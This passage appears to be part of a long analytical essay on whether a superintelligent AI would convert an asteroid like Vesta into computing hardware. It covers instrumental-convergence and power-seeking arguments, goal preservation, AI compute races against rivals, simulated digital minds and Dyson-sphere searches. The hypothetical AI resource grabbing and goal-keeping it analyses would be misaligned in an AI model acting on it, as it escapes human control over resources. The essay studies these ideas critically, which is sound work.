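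A strict maximiser could still look for stranger mistakes. Its memory might be faulty, or, as Bostrom mentions, it might be living in another superintelligence's simulation. There may always be another possibility to check, so he is right that a limited goal doesn't guarantee a limited demand for computing. But a very small risk can outweigh a very small gain. If the remaining doubt were one in 10²² and mining Vesta had a one in a trillion chance of destroying a paperclip, even a strict maximiser that wanted to keep its paperclips would not mine the asteroid.

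An AI that accepted "good enough" could stop much sooner. If it needed to be only 99.99 per cent sure, one check that found no error would be enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed agents of this kind, called satisficers, in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warned that they might not be safe, because a satisficer could easily reach its threshold by building a powerful maximiser.

Some goals give an AI a reason to stay small. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. A designer could also take some other goal and add a penalty for using matter, and the penalty could be tiny. If each kilogram subtracted only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of complete success, converting the asteroid Vesta would subtract 2.6 times that value. The penalty would have to cover matter used by any other machines the AI built, or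 the AI could avoid it by having them use the matter instead.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Several philosophers have questioned whether an AI would pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet few people try to become one, because it takes a long time and they might fail. If an AI only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, first improving its mind or developing new technology would only delay the delivery.

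People often reply that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the AI's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. If the AI's goals could be almost anything, nobody can be sure what it would count as a cost.

Gallow then asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found only three biases: towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. There was no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

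But the bias towards keeping later choices open could be large. Suppose one first step leads to 1,000 possible outcomes and another to ten, and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the 1,010. The step leading to 1,000 is then the right one 99 per cent of the time. If turning Vesta into adaptable machinery opened up many more outcomes than leaving it alone, which depends on the details of the decision, most random goals would favour doing so. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, though, so even a bias this strong might be a poor guide to the systems they build.

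Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends Bostrom. He proves that power, in a precise sense, is useful to agents with most possible goals. But we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, turning Vesta into a computer would allow things that turning it into telescopes would not, and vice versa. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that controlled the whole solar system could have both the computer and the telescopes.

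Sharadin makes a related objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an action can promote a goal only in comparison with some other action. For example, if emailing either the head of a department or the dean would get you a job, emailing the head may improve your chances compared with doing nothing, but not compared with emailing the dean. In the same way, the claim that taking Vesta would help the AI is incomplete until someone says what the AI would otherwise do. Sharadin adds that any general reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources is probably very weak.

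A weak reason to do something can be enough if there is no reason against it. An AI that could deliver the milk and convert Vesta at the same time would not have to choose between them. So Sharadin's objection is most serious when the two plans compete for the same time, machines or material.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual arguments don't show how far an AI would go to gain power. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The same reasoning applies to computing, since an AI may want a data centre without wanting to turn a planet into computing hardware.

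To support the claim that AI can understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. One reply is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do. The bank example also fits the Earth better than Vesta, because robbing a bank harms people and nobody lives on Vesta. An AI with decent values might see nothing wrong with using the asteroid.

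### A computer or a factory

The forum post *Prediction* argues that any uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth into a giant computer. Its example is an AI that wants as many tiny squiggles as possible. Such an AI could build squiggle factories at once, but it should first become more intelligent, because a better plan might let it fill the reachable universe with squiggles. It could also never be certain that it had no rivals. The post concludes that the AI might make no squiggles for millions or even billions of years.

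A commenter replied that intelligence is useful only up to a point. For example, no AI could beat a human chess master after giving away enough pieces at the start. An AI with a simple goal might soon learn nearly everything relevant to it, so the commenter expected the Earth to become mostly a factory. Another commenter objected that computers orbiting the Sun would be easier to cool, and the author accepted that a shell of them might be best in the long run.

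Suppose an AI uses a share x of Vesta for computing and the rest for factories, and its output is proportional to (1 − x)x^α, where α measures how much computing helps. Output is highest when x is α/(1 + α). If doubling the computing alone raised output by 10 per cent, α would be about 0.14 and the AI should use about 12 per cent of Vesta for computing. If doubling it raised output by only 1 per cent, the best share would be about 1.4 per cent.

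This assumes that thinking and production happen at the same time. The AI in *Prediction* would do its thinking first and then rebuild the computer as something else, so the main drawback would be delay. When a commenter suggested that an AI might value the near future more than the distant future, the author replied that waiting could be justified even at a high discount rate, because a universe of squiggles is so much larger than an Earth of squiggles.

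That answer fails for the most distant matter. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a squiggle made 100,000 years from now, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is worth less than 10⁻⁴³⁰ of one made today. The visible universe contains about 10²⁸ times as much ordinary matter as the Earth, which is far too little to make up the difference. An AI with this discount rate would care mostly about the nearest stars and would not wait millions of years to begin. Bostrom notes that such an AI might keep expanding anyway, because discounting reduces the value of the resources a later probe would use as much as it reduces the benefit of sending it.

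An AI that didn't discount the future could wait, provided it kept the same goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow found a bias towards doing so. With even a one in a million chance of losing its goal each year, an AI would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a million years, and practically no chance of keeping it for a billion.

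The AI might have other uses for the matter. One of the most valuable is probably sending out probes, but this would take very little of Vesta. If each probe weighed a tonne, the asteroid could supply about a million for every star in the Milky Way, and a single probe that could copy itself might be enough for all of them. Defences could use much more, since a thicker shield or another backup would always add a little safety. But one commenter on *Prediction* thought that the more computronium an AI built, the more likely it was that some part would malfunction and rebel. The author replied that the AI could double-check everything and build spare systems, which would take even more computronium.

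### Staying ahead of a rival

When two AIs compete, each may want more computing even if both would be just as well off with less. In Jones's Hex experiments, the results looked like a lottery in which each unit of computing was one ticket. If one side has x units and the other has y, the first side's chance of winning is x/(x + y).

If two sides start with equal computing power and only one doubles it, that side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The gain is the same whether each side started with a data centre of today or with computers on the scale of the asteroid Vesta. If both sides double their computing, the odds don't change.

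How far such a race would go depends on the value of the prize. Suppose two rivals compete in a lottery where each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total computing. In the stable outcome, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on computing. Together they spend half its value, yet each has the same chance of winning as if both had bought a single chip. With ten rivals, total spending rises to 90 per cent of the prize. Computing gives a smaller advantage in chess than in this lottery. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, each of two rivals should spend about 15 per cent of the prize.

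These shares don't depend on how much computing a given amount of resources provides. If that rises a trillionfold, both sides use a trillion times as much computing. A contest like this is a much better reason to build a planet-sized computer than the small remaining doubt about 32 paperclips. If the prize were control of all the planets, a quarter of their mass would be about 2.5 million times the mass of Vesta.

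Some evidence suggests that AIs with different goals would compete. *Summary of the sequence* describes simple simulations in which agents with unrelated goals tended to get in each other's way unless the researchers made their goals more alike. These were toy environments, so they are weak evidence about AIs that can negotiate. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that small intellectual advantages can grow quickly into dominance, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But as the article points out, the conquistadors and the people they conquered had much the same brains. Their history is better evidence for the value of technology and strategy than of a larger mind.

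*Prediction* forecasts that a race for computing will end with a single winner, because once computing is the only advantage that matters, an AI has nothing to gain by letting another AI with different goals keep any. This reasoning overlooks the resources that the race itself would use up. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades as long as it gains more by trade than by force. Two AIs of similar strength might both prefer a guaranteed half of the planets to a contest that used up half the planets' value.

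A single AI might also prepare for a rival it had never met. Suppose it sees a one in a million chance that a hostile AI exists somewhere, and thinks that AI's power is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 40 factors of ten. Each tenfold increase in its own computing then adds one in 40 million to its chance of being safe. Going from the world's AI chips in March 2026 to a swarm built from the asteroid Vesta would add about one in three million. A strict maximiser would accept that gain if it had no other use for the asteroid, but almost any other use would outweigh it.

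Known rivals could avoid the race by agreeing to keep their computers small, which would leave their odds unchanged and save resources. Each would need a way to catch the other cheating. A finished swarm would be hard to hide because of its heat, but a swarm could grow very fast. If one square kilometre of sheet took six months to grow into swarm Vesta, the sheets would cover only a thousandth of their final area five weeks before the end. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the mining machines as well as the computers. If the two sides could not trust the inspections, they might divide Vesta equally and each convert its half. Neither would then be more likely to win than before.

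## Simulated worlds and digital minds

An AI that uses computing power to solve problems usually gains less from each addition. But the number of digital minds it can run, or the time it can run them for, doubles whenever its computing power doubles. The value of each additional mind might fall. If it doesn't, and each mind is worth more than the resources it uses, the AI has no reason to stop adding computing power until it runs out of matter or energy.

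### Upkeep and what is left over

In *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people can make reasonable guesses about what such a machine would think about, because any large machine built to last needs certain abilities. It has to notice threats, such as an incoming comet, unless its designers make it tough enough to ignore them. It should plan, because comparing several ways to deflect the comet works better than a reflex. It also has to check its structure for damage and its calculations for errors. Finally, it needs a memory, probably with detailed records that it soon deletes and sparser ones that it keeps.

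Schwitzgebel thought that planning might need only a small portion of the machine, and defence a tiny percentage. He gave no figures, but a rough estimate is possible for Vesta. Suppose every football pitch's worth of sheet in swarm Vesta had its own caretaker program running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the central estimate for a human brain. Even with chips no more efficient than an H100, the roughly 36 million billion caretakers would use only about 0.003 per cent of the swarm's capacity.

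Checking for errors could take much more computing. If the swarm did every calculation three times and accepted the majority answer, two-thirds of its capacity would go on checking. But that would only increase the computing needed for its other work, and would not explain why it had so much work to do. The philosopher Tony Dardis made a similar point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. He asked what a Matrioshka brain would be doing with all its activity beyond the part explained by self-preservation and planning.

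Schwitzgebel's post suggests that much of the computing might be simulation. To predict where a thrown asteroid would go, the machine could simulate the throw. To remember what its creators were like, it could run accurate copies of them, and those copies might have to be real minds that did not know what they were. It might also create minds for company, or to play with its spare capacity. Schwitzgebel thought goals beyond survival would be hard to predict, and gave endless variations of Pac-Man as one possibility. Staying in working order takes so little computing power that the case for a planet-sized computer rests mostly on these other goals.

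### How many minds Vesta could run

The number depends on how much detail a mind needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated only the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a particular brain in a 2008 Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. They multiplied the number of parts in a model of the brain by the operations each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. For a model with 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, ten operations per connection per step and 1,000 steps per second, this method gives about 10¹⁹ operations per second, though their table gives 10¹⁸.

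Comparing these operations with Vesta's heat limit requires converting them into bit erasures. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital designs erase 8n² bits when multiplying two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. At 512 erasures per operation, solid Vesta could perform 2.7 × 10³² operations per second and swarm Vesta 2.1 × 10⁴¹.

| What the model includes | Operations per second for one mind | Solid Vesta | Swarm Vesta |
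|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is needed to match a brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ minds | 2 × 10²⁶ minds |
| Nerve cells and the signals between them | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ minds | 2 × 10²³ minds |
| Electrical activity in each part of a cell | 10²² | 27 billion minds | 2 × 10¹⁹ minds |
| Chemistry in each part of a cell | 10²⁵ | 27 million minds | 2 × 10¹⁶ minds |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | One second of one mind every 1,200 years | One second of one mind every 47 seconds |

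With chips no more efficient than an H100, all these numbers would be about 200,000 times smaller, but solid Vesta could still run more than a billion minds simulated at the level of nerve cells and their signals.

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in a workshop for the roadmap thought 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ were the most plausible levels, which leaves a ten-millionfold range in the number of minds. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approached the scale of a human brain, but with simplified nerve cells. They considered it unrealistic to simulate even one nerve cell atom by atom for long enough to be useful. By the roadmap's figures, solid Vesta could simulate about three cells molecule by molecule.

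The brain's energy use suggests that the more detailed models are wasteful. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith calculated that this could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature, or perform about 10¹⁹ 8-bit multiplications per second with present circuit designs. Running the 10²² model in swarm Vesta would take about 16,000 watts, even with circuits that reached the Landauer limit. Simulating a physical process step by step usually takes much more work than the process itself. An AI that wanted many minds, rather than exact copies of particular brains, would probably look for a design that used less energy.

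In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) made the same kind of calculation for ordinary computers. If a mind needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, the median of the estimates Grace used, all the world's hardware at the time could have run a few hundred minds. By the same estimate, the AI chips in use in March 2026 could run about 40,000.

Memory would not limit the number of minds in swarm Vesta. The roadmap allows about 10,000 terabytes for the 10²² model, and at ten atoms per bit, Vesta could store 5 × 10²⁷ such minds, far more than it could run. Moving the data quickly enough might be harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains. But each of the 2 × 10¹⁹ minds in swarm Vesta would occupy only about 12 square metres of sheet, so signals would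 travel only short distances.

### All of human history, or a teaspoon of water

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The product is actually 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, or 15 times his estimate. Swarm Vesta could perform even the larger total in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and solid Vesta in about 15 hours.

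No computer could finish a history that quickly, because each generation depends on the one before. If the simulated people thought 1,000 times as fast as real ones, 200,000 years of history would take 200 years. But in those 200 years, swarm Vesta could run about 90 trillion histories side by side.

Bostrom used numbers like these to argue that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilizations survive long enough to build such computers, almost none of the survivors run many simulations of their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. If only one civilization in a million ran 90 trillion histories, there would still be 90 million simulated histories for every real one.

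The argument does not establish that a superhuman AI would want to run such simulations. Bostrom suggested that it might learn nothing it needed to know from them, and that anyone who wanted pleasure could get it much more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. He thought it sensible to assign roughly equal probability to the three possibilities.

These estimates count only the minds. Simulating a world for them to live in need not take much more computing power, because human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits per second. A simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, draw distant stars roughly, and fill in microscopic details only when someone used a microscope. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimates that a world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second. That is negligible beside a mind that takes 10²²,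 but the least demanding minds take only 10¹⁵, so simulating their world could take almost as much computing power as simulating them.

Bostrom pointed out that computers inside the simulation are an exception, because their users can check the results. A simulation of the world in March 2026 would have to include up to 4 × 10²² operations per second on AI chips. Simulating eight billion minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would take 200 times as much. If the simulated chips' capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, within six years they would take more computing power to simulate than the minds.

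The computing power required also rises steeply if the physics must be accurate everywhere, even where no one is looking. *Simulation Inferences* gives an example from video games. A program that imitates the Super Nintendo console can run on a 300-megahertz processor if some inaccuracy is acceptable, but a very accurate one needs about 3,000 megahertz. Imitating the much simpler 1972 game *Pong* transistor by transistor would take about 15,000 megahertz.

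For a whole world, the difference is far larger. The roadmap allows 1,000 operations per molecule per step and 10¹⁵ steps per second. At that rate, swarm Vesta could simulate about six grams of water in real time, a little more than a teaspoonful. Simulating one second of the whole Earth atom by atom would take it about 2 × 10¹⁹ years, more than a billion times the age of the universe. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, but that is only about one operation per atom per second, which is far too few. An exact quantum simulation would be even harder.

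So simulating realistic physics could use the computing power of any number of planets, but it is hard to see who would benefit. The people in the simulation would not notice less detailed physics unless they looked closely, and an AI that wanted to know how a teaspoon of water behaves could observe a real one.

### The moral case for filling matter with minds

Some philosophers think that a universe with more happy minds is better, and that leaving matter idle is therefore a loss. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by each could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human mind needs at most about 10¹⁷. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would then prevent about 10³⁸ possible lives.

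Bostrom later made a similar estimate for all the matter a civilization could eventually reach. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, that matter could provide at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life, and at that rate swarm Vesta could provide about 200 trillion lives' worth of experience every second.

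Anyone who accepts this reasoning has a very strong reason to turn asteroids into computers, but not to hurry. Bostrom argued that the possible future is so long that safety matters much more than speed. He estimated that lowering the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom also argued that digital minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. Such minds could need few resources to run, think quickly, and multiply in minutes, and their designers might give them stronger pleasures or desires that were easier to satisfy. If so, an impartial AI might give them nearly everything, which would be alarming for humans.

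Shulman and Bostrom suggested that a compromise could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the digital minds would lose hardly anything, and in a much richer world the humans could still be extremely well off. With swarm Vesta, each human would get over four gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. This makes the case for using Vesta easier to accept, since nobody would have to give up anything they already had. That case still depends on whether the minds would be conscious and whether creating them would do any good.

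### Whether the minds would be conscious

Bostrom assumed that consciousness does not depend on living cells, and that a computer that reproduced the brain's processes in enough detail would also have experiences. He considered this widely accepted, but not beyond dispute. The philosopher John Searle argued against this view, saying that a simulated fire does not burn anything, so there is no reason to expect a simulated mind to think or feel.

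*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts part of this objection. Neither a film of a brain nor a table of stored answers is conscious, and a machine that merely behaves like a person may lack whatever inside the brain produces experience. But the paper argues that if a computer reproduced the brain's pattern of causes and effects, so that changing one part changed the others as it would in the brain, its material alone would be no reason to deny that it was conscious.

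Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish imitating a person from copying one. A language model trained on someone's diary could write in that person's style. If asked about a childhood event that the diary did not mention, it would probably make something up, whereas a faithful copy of the brain would remember the event or know that it had forgotten.

*Simulation Inferences* points out that a programmer can save a great deal of computing by storing results and reusing them. This does no harm when simulating clouds and rivers, but in a simulated mind it could replace the process that produces consciousness with something closer to a table of answers. The simulations that need the least computing might therefore contain no conscious minds.

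Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, go further and argue that consciousness depends on the physical connections in the hardware. They conclude that ordinary digital computers would have almost none, whatever program they ran. If they are right, the builders would need hardware connected more like a brain, and the estimates based on digital chips would no longer apply.

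An AI that was unsure whether digital minds were conscious could multiply the number of minds by the chance that they were. With a 10 per cent chance, 2 × 10²³ minds would count as 2 × 10²², which is still enormous. But if the minds all ran on the same kind of hardware, probably either all of them would be conscious or none would. An AI that relied on the average would then have a 90 per cent chance of turning Vesta into a machine that benefited nobody.

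### Copies, and lives that nobody would miss

Copying a digital mind would be much easier than making a new one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that mapping a nerve cell and its connections cost about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion nerve cells of a human brain would cost almost $9 trillion, while copying the finished file would cost very little. The quickest way to fill Vesta with digital minds might therefore be to run 2 × 10²³ copies of one happy mind.

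Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If the universe is large enough, every possible experience probably already exists somewhere. Hurting someone would then add no pain to the universe if identical experiences counted only once, which is very hard to believe. But someone who values variety as well as happiness, as many people do, can agree that a second copy's pain matters and still doubt that a trillionth identical happy day is worth turning an asteroid into computers.

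An AI could easily avoid exact copies. Just 78 yes-or-no differences, such as choosing tea or coffee on each of 78 mornings, are enough to distinguish 2 × 10²³ minds. But lives that differ only in this way seem barely more valuable than exact copies. If value depends on how different the lives are, it could level off long before Vesta was full.

A deeper disagreement is about whether extra happy lives make the world better at all. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its well-being, so adding any life worth living is an improvement. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral, because someone who never exists does not miss anything. An AI that agreed with Narveson would not consider the possibility of creating 2 × 10²³ minds a reason to use Vesta.

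The total view also implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion, and even some supporters of the total view dislike it. Swarm Vesta would make the choice between two such populations a practical one. It could run ten million times as many minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each as at 10²². If each of the smaller minds had a life only a hundred-thousandth as good, the total would still be 100 times as large.

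Judging a world by its average well-being avoids this result, but it implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly happier. Philosophers have found no rule for comparing populations that avoids all such consequences, and a superhuman AI might not find one either. Its demand for computing could then depend on which of these consequences its designers were most willing to accept.

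### Simulating people who suffer

A faithful simulation of human history would include its wars, famines and diseases. For most of that history, nearly half of all children died before growing up, so a single run would repeat tens of billions of those deaths. Running 90 trillion histories would multiply that number by 90 trillion. If the simulated people were conscious, it is hard to see what the AI could learn that would justify this.

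Bostrom considered whether advanced civilizations might all forbid such simulations. He replied that creating a human race is not clearly wrong, since most people are glad that humanity exists, and that a ban would need someone able to enforce it. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody would ever run such a simulation, but it is a weak defence of running one, because a simulator could choose a world without famine and parents cannot.

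A simulator might remove the suffering but keep the memories of it. Bostrom mentioned this as a far-fetched possibility, and Schwitzgebel imagined an AI that allowed real pleasure in its simulations but only false memories of pain. The simulated people would then have false beliefs about their own lives, though most would probably prefer this to real pain.

An AI could also create suffering minds without meaning to. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that the best way to predict a person's behavior might be to build a model so accurate that it was itself a person. Deleting the model after use might then be a kind of killing. He proposed looking for a test to identify programs that are definitely not people, so that the AI could run only those. The test could reject some harmless programs as long as it never passed a person, but nobody has found such a test.

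At this scale, even rare failures in well-designed minds could cause a lot of misery. If one in a million of the 2 × 10¹⁹ minds in the middle row of the table were miserable, that would be 20 trillion minds, about 2,500 times the present population of the Earth. Someone who thinks that preventing misery matters more than creating happiness could reasonably conclude that Vesta should stay as it is.

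### Fewer but richer lives

An AI could instead use the computing to give each mind a better life. Suppose the value of a mind's life grows as c^β, where c is the computing it uses. A computer with capacity C can run C/c such minds, so the total value is proportional to C × c^(β−1). This total is highest with the smallest minds that still count if β is less than 1, and with a single mind as large as the computer can run if β is more than 1.

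In essays from 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that the benefits of a larger mind could grow faster than its size. Learning is enjoyable, but it uses up what there is to learn, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. More intelligent minds exhaust simple games sooner, but they can also enjoy things that simpler minds cannot understand. Humans can have far more kinds of fun than chimpanzees can, and Yudkowsky thought this difference was much greater than the difference in brain size. A mind might therefore have to keep growing to keep enjoying itself for a very long time. He named the busy beaver numbers as an endless source of new insights.

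Yudkowsky also defended boredom. An AI that never got bored might find the single most enjoyable experience and repeat it forever, which most people would consider a terrible waste of a universe. An AI that shared the human taste for novelty would need more computing power for the same number of minds, because it could not store one perfect moment and replay it.

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people can alter their own feelings. They could switch off boredom, but a life can be monotonous even if the person living it is always fascinated. Bostrom suggested that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people and to traditions. Of these, only rich experience clearly calls for larger minds, and friendship and tradition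 need far fewer than 2 × 10²³ people.

Minds that live a long time could need more matter even if they never became more intelligent. At the rate Bostrom gives for the human senses, storing everything a person sees, hears and feels would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits a year. If swarm Vesta ran 2 × 10²⁶ of the minds that need the least computing and kept all their experiences, it would fill its storage in about 600 years. It would then have to delete some memories or get more matter. With 2 × 10¹⁹ of the more detailed minds, the storage would last about six billion years.

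## Searches for star-sized computers, and the case for computing later

If advanced civilizations usually turned their stars into power supplies for computers, astronomers should be able to see some of these stars. The computers would absorb starlight and give off heat, so a star behind a thick swarm of computing sheets would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. Astronomers have found no confirmed example. One explanation is that the civilizations exist but are waiting for the universe to cool.

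### Waste heat from galaxies

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed this kind of search in 1960, and astronomers now call a structure that collects a star's light a Dyson sphere. In the simplest model, the structure absorbs a fraction γ of the light, dimming the star by that fraction, and radiates the absorbed power at its own temperature. At 300 kelvin, the radiation is strongest at about 10 micrometres, some 20 times the wavelength of visible light.

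Earth's atmosphere glows at the same wavelengths, so the best searches use satellites. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), NASA's WISE satellite was 1,000 times as sensitive as IRAS, which most earlier searches had used. WISE could also show the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies, which let astronomers look for civilizations that had spread around most of the stars in a galaxy.

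*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reported that no galaxy in the sample was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat, and that only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half.

Those 50 probably have a natural explanation, because dust warmed by starlight also gives off infrared. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) could therefore set only loose limits on waste heat in dusty galaxies, but much tighter ones in galaxies with little dust. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used radio waves to tell warm dust from waste heat. Galaxies that are forming stars usually give off infrared and radio waves in a fairly steady ratio, but waste heat would add only infrared. Among 93 suspicious galaxies,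 those brighter in infrared also tended to be brighter in radio, which suggests that nearly all of them are natural.

The tightest limits on Dyson spheres came in August 2026. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) fitted models of stars, gas, dust and Dyson spheres to 129 nearby galaxies, and including Dyson spheres did not improve the fit for any galaxy. In quiet galaxies, Dyson spheres could typically be absorbing no more than 0.3 per cent of the starlight. That limit still allows a swarm with the mass of the asteroid Vesta around every star, since each swarm would absorb only 0.09 per cent of its star's light if it orbited at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

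### Project Hephaistos and its seven candidates

Searches of individual stars can find civilizations that never left home. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of them at the two wavelengths where a Dyson sphere should stand out most. The researchers compared these with 220,745 models of stars in which a structure at 100 to 700 kelvin absorbed at least a tenth of the light. About 11,000 stars matched a model well. Seven remained after the researchers removed stars in dusty clouds, faint detections and other problem cases. All seven were small, dim stars called red dwarfs, and no known natural process easily explained their infrared glow.

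But WISE's images are too blurry to separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. By 2025, radio observations had shown that the extra light from one candidate, G, came from a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other six candidates and three newer ones against older surveys. They found strong evidence of a background object for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E and F, and no obvious sign of one for D.

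The James Webb Space Telescope showed that candidate D also has a galaxy close to it in the sky. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports galaxies about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from both D and E. A Dyson sphere at the expected temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so the infrared light clearly came from elsewhere. At 15 micrometres, the star in candidate D supplied only about 2 per cent of the light. Five of the seven candidates therefore have a good natural explanation, and the weaker evidence for A and F points the same way.

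Suazo and colleagues had expected such coincidences to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 had a bright enough galaxy behind it. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected in the mid-infrared, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE detected some of these stars only because a galaxy had added its light to theirs. For all 5 million stars, the same rate gives about 60 cases, though other checks would have removed many of them.

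### What an empty search can show

An earlier stage of Project Hephaistos examined more than 100 million stars and concluded that, in the best case, at most about one in 100,000 has a Dyson sphere of the kind it looked for. That figure is an upper limit on the share of stars with advanced civilizations multiplied by the share of those civilizations that build Dyson spheres. If only one star in a million has ever had such a civilization, every one of them could have built a Dyson sphere without exceeding the limit. The search is therefore very weak evidence about what a superhuman AI would want.

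The galaxy searches are more informative, because a single civilization that kept expanding could change a whole galaxy. If one galaxy in 30,000 had lost more than 85 per cent of its starlight to computers, a search of 100,000 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. Such galaxies are therefore probably rarer than one in 30,000. Their absence is also hard to explain by saying that civilizations have other interests. Dyson's rule, which Wright quotes, was that one technological society in a million might feel driven to do anything physically possible, however big or crazy. If many civilizations could have spread across a galaxy, one of them probably would have.

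Smaller computers could easily escape notice. The asteroid belt has about nine times the mass of Vesta, so a civilization could turn a belt that size into sheets at the Earth's distance from its star and absorb less than 1 per cent of the star's light. Project Hephaistos looked for structures that absorb 10 per cent or more.

Infrared searches could also miss a very cold computer. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a computer should run fairly warm if building material is the main limit, but much colder if the main limit is the total energy available over the life of the universe. The colder computer would glow at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio.

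In *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues imagine computers that assemble themselves from the dust blowing off an old star. They would form a cloud about the size of the solar system, with a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin. The WISE infrared space telescope saw about 200 objects that roughly match this description, but they aren't convincing candidates because dust from an old star can be warm even if it contains no computers.

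### Whether nested shells help

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain was supposed to get more computation out of a star by using its energy several times. Wright found that this does not work for an ideal computer. A shell at temperature T that takes in all the light of a star with output L and surface temperature T* can erase at most

r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

bits per second. Suppose the star's surface is at 6,000 kelvin and there is an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin and an outer one at 300. The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/6,000, and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. When we add them, the 1/1,000 terms cancel and leave 1/300 − 1/6,000, which is what the outer shell could have done alone. The inner shell does about a quarter of the work, but the total stays the same. If the shells' engines are less than ideal, adding the inner one reduces the total.

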